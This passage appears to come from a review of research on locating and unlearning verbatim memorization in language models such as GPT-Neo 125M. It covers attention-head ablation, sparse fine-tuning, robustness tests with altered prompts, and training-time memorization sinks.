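Stoehr's team fine-tuned the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, wherever in the network they were. Later papers sometimes credit L1H2 with more than the original experiments showed. For example, Eichin and colleagues write that the team ended memorization by fine-tuning a single attention head.

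In the original study, Stoehr and colleagues tested individual heads causally with activation patching, and L1H2 didn't stand out. For each of 50 memorized paragraphs, they picked the prefix token whose replacement changed the continuation most, and the first continuation token that changed as a result. They ran the model on the original and altered prefixes, copied one head's query, key or value vector at the replaced token from one run into the other, and measured the change in loss at the first changed token.

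Copying a vector from the altered run into the original one changed the loss by less than 0.1, whichever head the vector came from. In the other direction, the largest changes were above 0.6. One would expect this difference if several heads carry the same information and can replace one another. At the replaced token, the large activation gradients were in the queries and keys of layer 2.

This tests the proposed role of L1H2 fairly directly. If the model recognized the newsletter because L1H2 attended to the word "email", that information would have to pass through the head's value vector at "email", which is one of the vectors the authors swapped.

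In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched the same model for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is enough to produce a given behaviour. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M recites perfectly and shortened each prefix until the model no longer recited the passage. At that point, a single token determines whether the model continues with the memorized text. For example, after "is a Pakistani field" it continues with "hockey", as in the original, but after "is a Pakistani politician" it continues with "who".

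A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, controlled much of this. When the researchers fed those connections values from the prefix that leads away from the memorized text, the model's accuracy on memorized tokens fell from 97% to 12%. The circuit also worked on computer code and general web pages, but it performed poorly when they used zeros or average values instead of values from the matching prefix. It may mostly carry the last word to the output, and any model needs the last word, "field", to predict "hockey". Lasy and colleagues wonder whether their smallest circuits capture the whole mechanism. They propose that a compact trigger circuit starts the recitation, while the text itself is spread through the network. L1H2 could belong to such a trigger, but they measured whole circuits and didn't isolate its contribution.

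Eichin and colleagues set the weights of one attention head at a time to zero in Pythia, in the three attention layers where the gradients of different memorized passages agreed most. For most heads, this made little difference. But without head 0 of layer 0, the model could recite only 6 of 64 memorized passages, 5 of them frequently repeated in the training data and 1 rare. Its loss on non-memorized text rose by about 0.25, which raises its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by about 28%.

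That is the best evidence so far that a single low-layer head can be critical to recitation. It is still hard to tell how specific the effect is, because exact recitation is easily disrupted. If damage to the model gave each token an independent 7% chance of being wrong, fewer than a tenth of 32-token continuations would be fully correct. The researchers also found no such head in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more. They suspect that larger models have several copies of the mechanism, but they searched only three layers of each model.

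Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's experiments with larger models also suggest that many heads contribute to recitation. They gave every attention head an on/off switch and trained only the switches, turning off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia articles from the WikiText benchmark. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random, repeating this five times. In the table, a passage counts as recited if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduces the next 32.

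| Model | Heads removed | Recited before | Recited after | After random removal | Perplexity before / after / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 |

Removing the selected heads from GPT-2 XL reduced recitation by 91.5%. Removing heads at random reduced it further but ruined the model. The selection therefore found heads that the model could do without on Wikipedia text, many of which it needed for recitation, rather than the heads that memorize. The slight improvement in perplexity applies only to the benchmark that guided the selection. GPT-2 XL's memorized passages came from general web pages, and the pruned model may have become worse at predicting any web page.

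When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the switches on another benchmark, LAMBADA, they got a different set of 558 heads, and removing those heads cut the number of passages GPT-2 XL recited to 1,133. They conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads and not confined to a few critical ones. That is plausible, but the two sets' sizes add up to 1,287 and the model has only 1,200 heads, so at least 87 heads are in both sets. A few critical heads could be among them.

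## Unlearning by fine-tuning one weight in a thousand

The most direct test of the gradient results was to train only the weights they identified. Stoehr and colleagues found that this stopped much of the recitation, while training the same number of random weights did not. But they counted a paragraph as unlearned if the model no longer recited it when given its original prefix, and other researchers later found that slightly different prompts often recovered the text.

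### A loss with two terms

The fine-tuning had to make the model forget some paragraphs without changing what it wrote elsewhere. The contrastive objective has one term for each aim:

$$\mathrm{CO}_{\downarrow} = -\mathrm{NLL}(x^{\mathrm{M}};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(x^{\mathrm{NM}}),\; p_{\theta_0}(x^{\mathrm{NM}})\big)$$

Here $x^{\mathrm{M}}$ is a memorized paragraph, $x^{\mathrm{NM}}$ is a batch of non-memorized ones, $\theta$ denotes the weights being trained, and $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, which stay fixed. Training lowers the total loss. The first term has a minus sign, so lowering it raises the NLL of the memorized paragraph and makes its true continuation less probable.

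The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Suppose the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the fine-tuned model gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.02. If it gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.55. The non-memorized paragraphs serve as controls, because this term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on them.

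The objective comes from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023), which used it on image classifiers that had memorized atypical pictures. Stoehr and colleagues adapted it to text, computed it for 50 memorized paragraphs with randomly drawn batches of controls, and combined the gradients.

As the formula stands, the controls do not affect which weights the researchers select. They choose the weights before training, when the two models are still identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. This leaves only the gradient of the ordinary NLL on memorized paragraphs, with its sign reversed. Unsurprisingly, then, the value matrix of head L1H2 stands out under both losses, and the second result adds little independent evidence for the first.

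### Ten steps on 85,000 weights

Stoehr and colleagues excluded the token embeddings, position embeddings, final output matrix and all bias terms from the search. The remaining 600 attention and MLP matrices contain 84,934,656 weights, so 0.1% is about 85,000. The value matrix of L1H2 has only 49,152 weights, so at least two fifths of the selected weights were in other matrices.

The researchers computed the gradient of the objective for every weight, selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients, and froze the rest. They then trained the same selected weights for ten steps with Adam, a standard optimizer. For comparison, they also tried training all the weights, and training a random 0.1%.

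Stoehr and colleagues aimed to lower the EM of memorized paragraphs from 50 to 0. For the controls, they compared the model's new continuation with its continuation from before fine-tuning, so an EM of 50 meant that the text had not changed. Training only the selected weights lowered the EM of memorized paragraphs more than training all the weights did, and it changed the controls less. Even so, the researchers found it difficult to remove memorized paragraphs without changing the controls. This may be partly due to the measure, since even a slight change in the weights can alter the model's continuation of non-memorized text.

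The failure of the random weights is weaker evidence for localization than it looks. On its first step, Adam moves every trainable weight by nearly the same distance $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. For a selected set of weights $S$ with gradients $g_d$, the loss therefore changes by about

$$\eta\sum_{d\in S}|g_d|$$

For a fixed number of weights, this sum is greatest when $S$ contains the weights with the largest absolute gradients. A random selection would almost certainly do worse at the start of training, wherever the model stores the text. The comparison confirms that the gradients predict the effect of small changes, which they do by definition.

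The same approximation implies that training all the weights should change the loss most, so it doesn't explain why the small selection did better. Perhaps moving every weight incurs the penalty on the controls sooner. Comparing the selected weights with high-gradient weights from the upper layers alone would be more informative, because it would show whether their location matters apart from the size of their gradients.

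### Training towards a different text

The contrastive objective makes the original continuation less likely but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Stoehr and colleagues also tried an editing version that trains the model towards a perturbed continuation, the text it writes after one token of the prefix has changed. The objective should be

$$\mathrm{CO}_{\leftrightarrow} = \mathrm{NLL}(x^{\mathrm{PM}};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(x^{\mathrm{NM}}),\; p_{\theta_0}(x^{\mathrm{NM}})\big)$$

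where $x^{\mathrm{PM}}$ is the perturbed paragraph. The published formula has $x^{\mathrm{M}}$ in its place. Taken literally, that would train the model to recite the memorized paragraph even more reliably, but the accompanying text makes the intended target clear.

Fine-tuning the selected 0.1% of weights worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them, but editing was harder than unlearning. One likely reason is that a single wrong token is enough to end a recitation, while a complete edit requires the model to produce 50 particular tokens. Even a perfect edit can leave most of the memorized text in place, as it would for the sign-up form from *The Nation*, because the perturbed version used as the target is nearly identical to the original.

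### Asking for the same passage differently

A model with an EM of 0 may still have the passage memorized. Huang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-Neo 125M had memorized a 64-digit hexadecimal code. The prompt contained the code's first eight digits. After unlearning, the model got the next digits wrong, so the EM was 0, but a little further on it wrote 21 consecutive digits of the original. When the researchers cut the first five characters from the prompt, the model produced all 56 remaining digits correctly.

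That example comes from their stress test of unlearning methods. They used Stoehr and colleagues' code to fine-tune GPT-Neo 125M in two ways, updating either all the weights (gradient ascent) or only the 0.1% with the largest gradients. They took ten steps with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the settings in the original team's notebook. For comparison, they pruned 0.1% of the model's neurons with a method from Chang and colleagues.

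The researchers then tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Some extended the original with up to 20 tokens of the continuation, while others dropped tokens from the beginning. Others replaced one word or run of digits with a similar one that ChatGPT suggested. The table gives the average number of tokens that matched the memorized continuation, with standard deviations. For the altered prompts, it counts only the longest match for each passage.

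| Method | Original prompt | Longer or shorter prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 19 ± 18 | 35 ± 15 | 31 ± 21 |
| Sparse fine-tuning, 0.1% of weights | 23 ± 20 | 36 ± 16 | 34 ± 21 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 ± 4 | 14 ± 8 | 11 ± 10 |

With gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the model still recited 22% of the passages in full from the original prompt and 56% from the altered prompts. Sparse fine-tuning also didn't make the model forget more here. It left slightly longer matches than gradient ascent, though the difference is small relative to the spread.

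A small change to the prompt can make the model recite a memorized paragraph even after gradient ascent to unlearn it. On a notice from the California courts, the model began correctly but went wrong at a rule number, writing "rule 8. coli". Once the prompt included the first digits of that number, the model completed the rest of the notice word for word. It also recited the whole continuation when the opening words "NOT TO BE" were replaced with "stay", which makes no sense there.

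Taking the longest match over 1,000 prompts raises the score by itself. If each altered prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a full recitation, 63% of passages would be recited at least once. The rise from 22% to 56% therefore doesn't mean that a typical altered prompt works better than the original. Some prompts also contain part of the answer. Running the same prompts on a model that had never seen the passages could measure this effect. But chance can't account for 56 correct hexadecimal digits, and someone trying to extract private data needs only one prompt that works.

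Neuron pruning worked better on the altered prompts, although the model often responded to them with repetitive text. It also failed on Shakespeare's first sonnet. The pruned model no longer continued the poem from its opening lines, but it still continued it correctly when the prompt included a few more lines.

### Whether it helps to know where a text is

Stoehr and colleagues presented their fine-tuning as a check that localization can inform editing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues had already questioned this kind of check in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen component was necessary, or the best one to change, because the same edit might have worked elsewhere in the network.

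They tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name until the model could no longer give the right answer, then restored the internal values of a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to rewrite one MLP matrix so that the model gave a false answer, and repeated this at different layers.

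The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if localization helped. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Since ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, tracing had little variation left to explain. Still, the high success rate shows that researchers can overwrite a fact by editing any of many places in the network.

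Causal tracing might have found the wrong places. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing where the model stored the material. They trained a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors, leaving out a tenth of them. They then taught it the missing tenth by updating only a random 10% of its value vectors, the rows of the MLP output matrices. Finally, they tried to make the model unlearn that tenth by changing either the same value vectors or another random 10% that didn't overlap with them.

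Lee and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They found no significant difference in the trade-off between forgetting and keeping other knowledge, whether they changed the region that stored the material or a different one. With negative preference optimization (NPO), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.619 when they changed the true storage region and 0.625 when they changed the other. They could also bring the outputs of the MLP blocks close to those of a model that had never seen the material by changing only weights outside the storage region.

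Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, got a similar result with 36 synthetic facts planted in known parts of Qwen2.5-7B. Their localization score separated the storage sites from the alternatives almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance). But the storage site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of the 36 facts. Changing a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices, worked better for 35 of them, so where a fact was stored hardly mattered. Qian and colleagues recommend choosing weights by the predicted effect of the unlearning update minus the predicted damage to other behaviour. The 0.1% selection in GPT-Neo does roughly the first half of this, which could explain why it worked even if the selected weights don't contain the paragraphs.

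However, Guo, Syed and colleagues hypothesize in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that edits are most robust at the stage where a model looks up a fact. If an edit only blocks a later stage that extracts the answer, the knowledge remains in the network and someone may find another way to get it out. An ordinary test of the model's answers might not reveal that the knowledge is still there.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) looked for that difference. They planted the personal details of 1,200 invented people in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. The researchers then tested whether unlearning methods could remove the details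 of people in three groups and keep those of people in the other three.

The researchers scored each method by how well its changes to the weights distinguished the storage sites from the rest of the network. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the test on email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both try to locate knowledge before changing it, scored 0.500. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't try to locate anything, scored 0.515, even though it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. An "oracle" method, which was given the details' locations and could change only those weights, scored 0.915.

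Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the details were gone by fine-tuning the models on other people's data and then prompting them 200 times for each of 100 people they were supposed to have forgotten. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses. AlphaEdit and MemFlex left a large share of the addresses recoverable, and SimNPO was in between. But SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model.

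The oracle also did much less damage. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of data it removed. With the oracle, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.7.

Lee and colleagues ran a different test, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with these. They measured what the models could still produce straight after unlearning and did not try to bring the material back with further training. Boglioni and colleagues did try, but their oracle differed from SimNPO in its training objective as well as in its knowledge of the storage sites. Running the oracle's objective on the same number of weights outside those sites would show how much of the benefit came from the location. Without that comparison, the LACUNA results are some evidence that changing the right weights makes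 unlearning more durable, but not conclusive evidence.

It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to GPT-Neo's paragraphs. LACUNA has clear storage sites because its makers created them to hold short personal details, whereas GPT-Neo learned its paragraphs in ordinary training. Boglioni and colleagues caution that memories in models trained this way may not be very localized, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parts of the network from the start.

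### Confining memorization during training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, designed a way to do this for repeated text. They first showed why removal afterwards is difficult. They trained one model on 100 short stories, each repeated 128 times, and another on stories with strings of random tokens attached. Pruning neurons to remove the memorized text harmed the model's general ability more when that text was a natural story. They argue that the model memorizes natural text partly with the same features it uses for general language, and prove in a simplified mathematical model that training can favour this arrangement.

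The first attempt at separation let repeated texts update one set of neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other texts update another. The model learned less well because most of it could no longer learn from the repeated texts. Removing the memorization neurons after training made it even worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

The version that worked builds on Maini and colleagues' study of image classifiers, where some neurons were active only for particular training examples. Switching off those neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled handwritten digits from 100% to 0.1%, with little effect on correctly labelled ones. In the language models, all texts share 70% of the neurons in each MLP block, and the other 30% are "sinks". Each text has an identifier that switches on the same subset of sinks whenever the text appears.

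During training, many texts reinforce general patterns, so the shared neurons retain them. Other texts don't reinforce the exact wording of one passage, and their updates partly erase it from the shared neurons between repetitions. The wording accumulates in the sinks for that passage because they are inactive most of the time, which protects what they have learned. After training, the developer removes all the sinks.

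In the experiment with repeated stories, the model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to roughly two thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones. Some memorization therefore remained in the shared neurons. Loss also doesn't measure how many passages the models could still recite, and Ghosal and colleagues leave tests against deliberate extraction to future work.

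The developer must also know which training texts are copies of one another. The method tolerated wrong identifiers for up to 10% of the repetitions but worked much less well at 50%. That could be a problem with web text, where many copies differ by a few words and a developer might give them different identifiers. And the sinks must be in place from the start of training, so they can't help with a model that has already been trained, such as GPT-Neo 125M.
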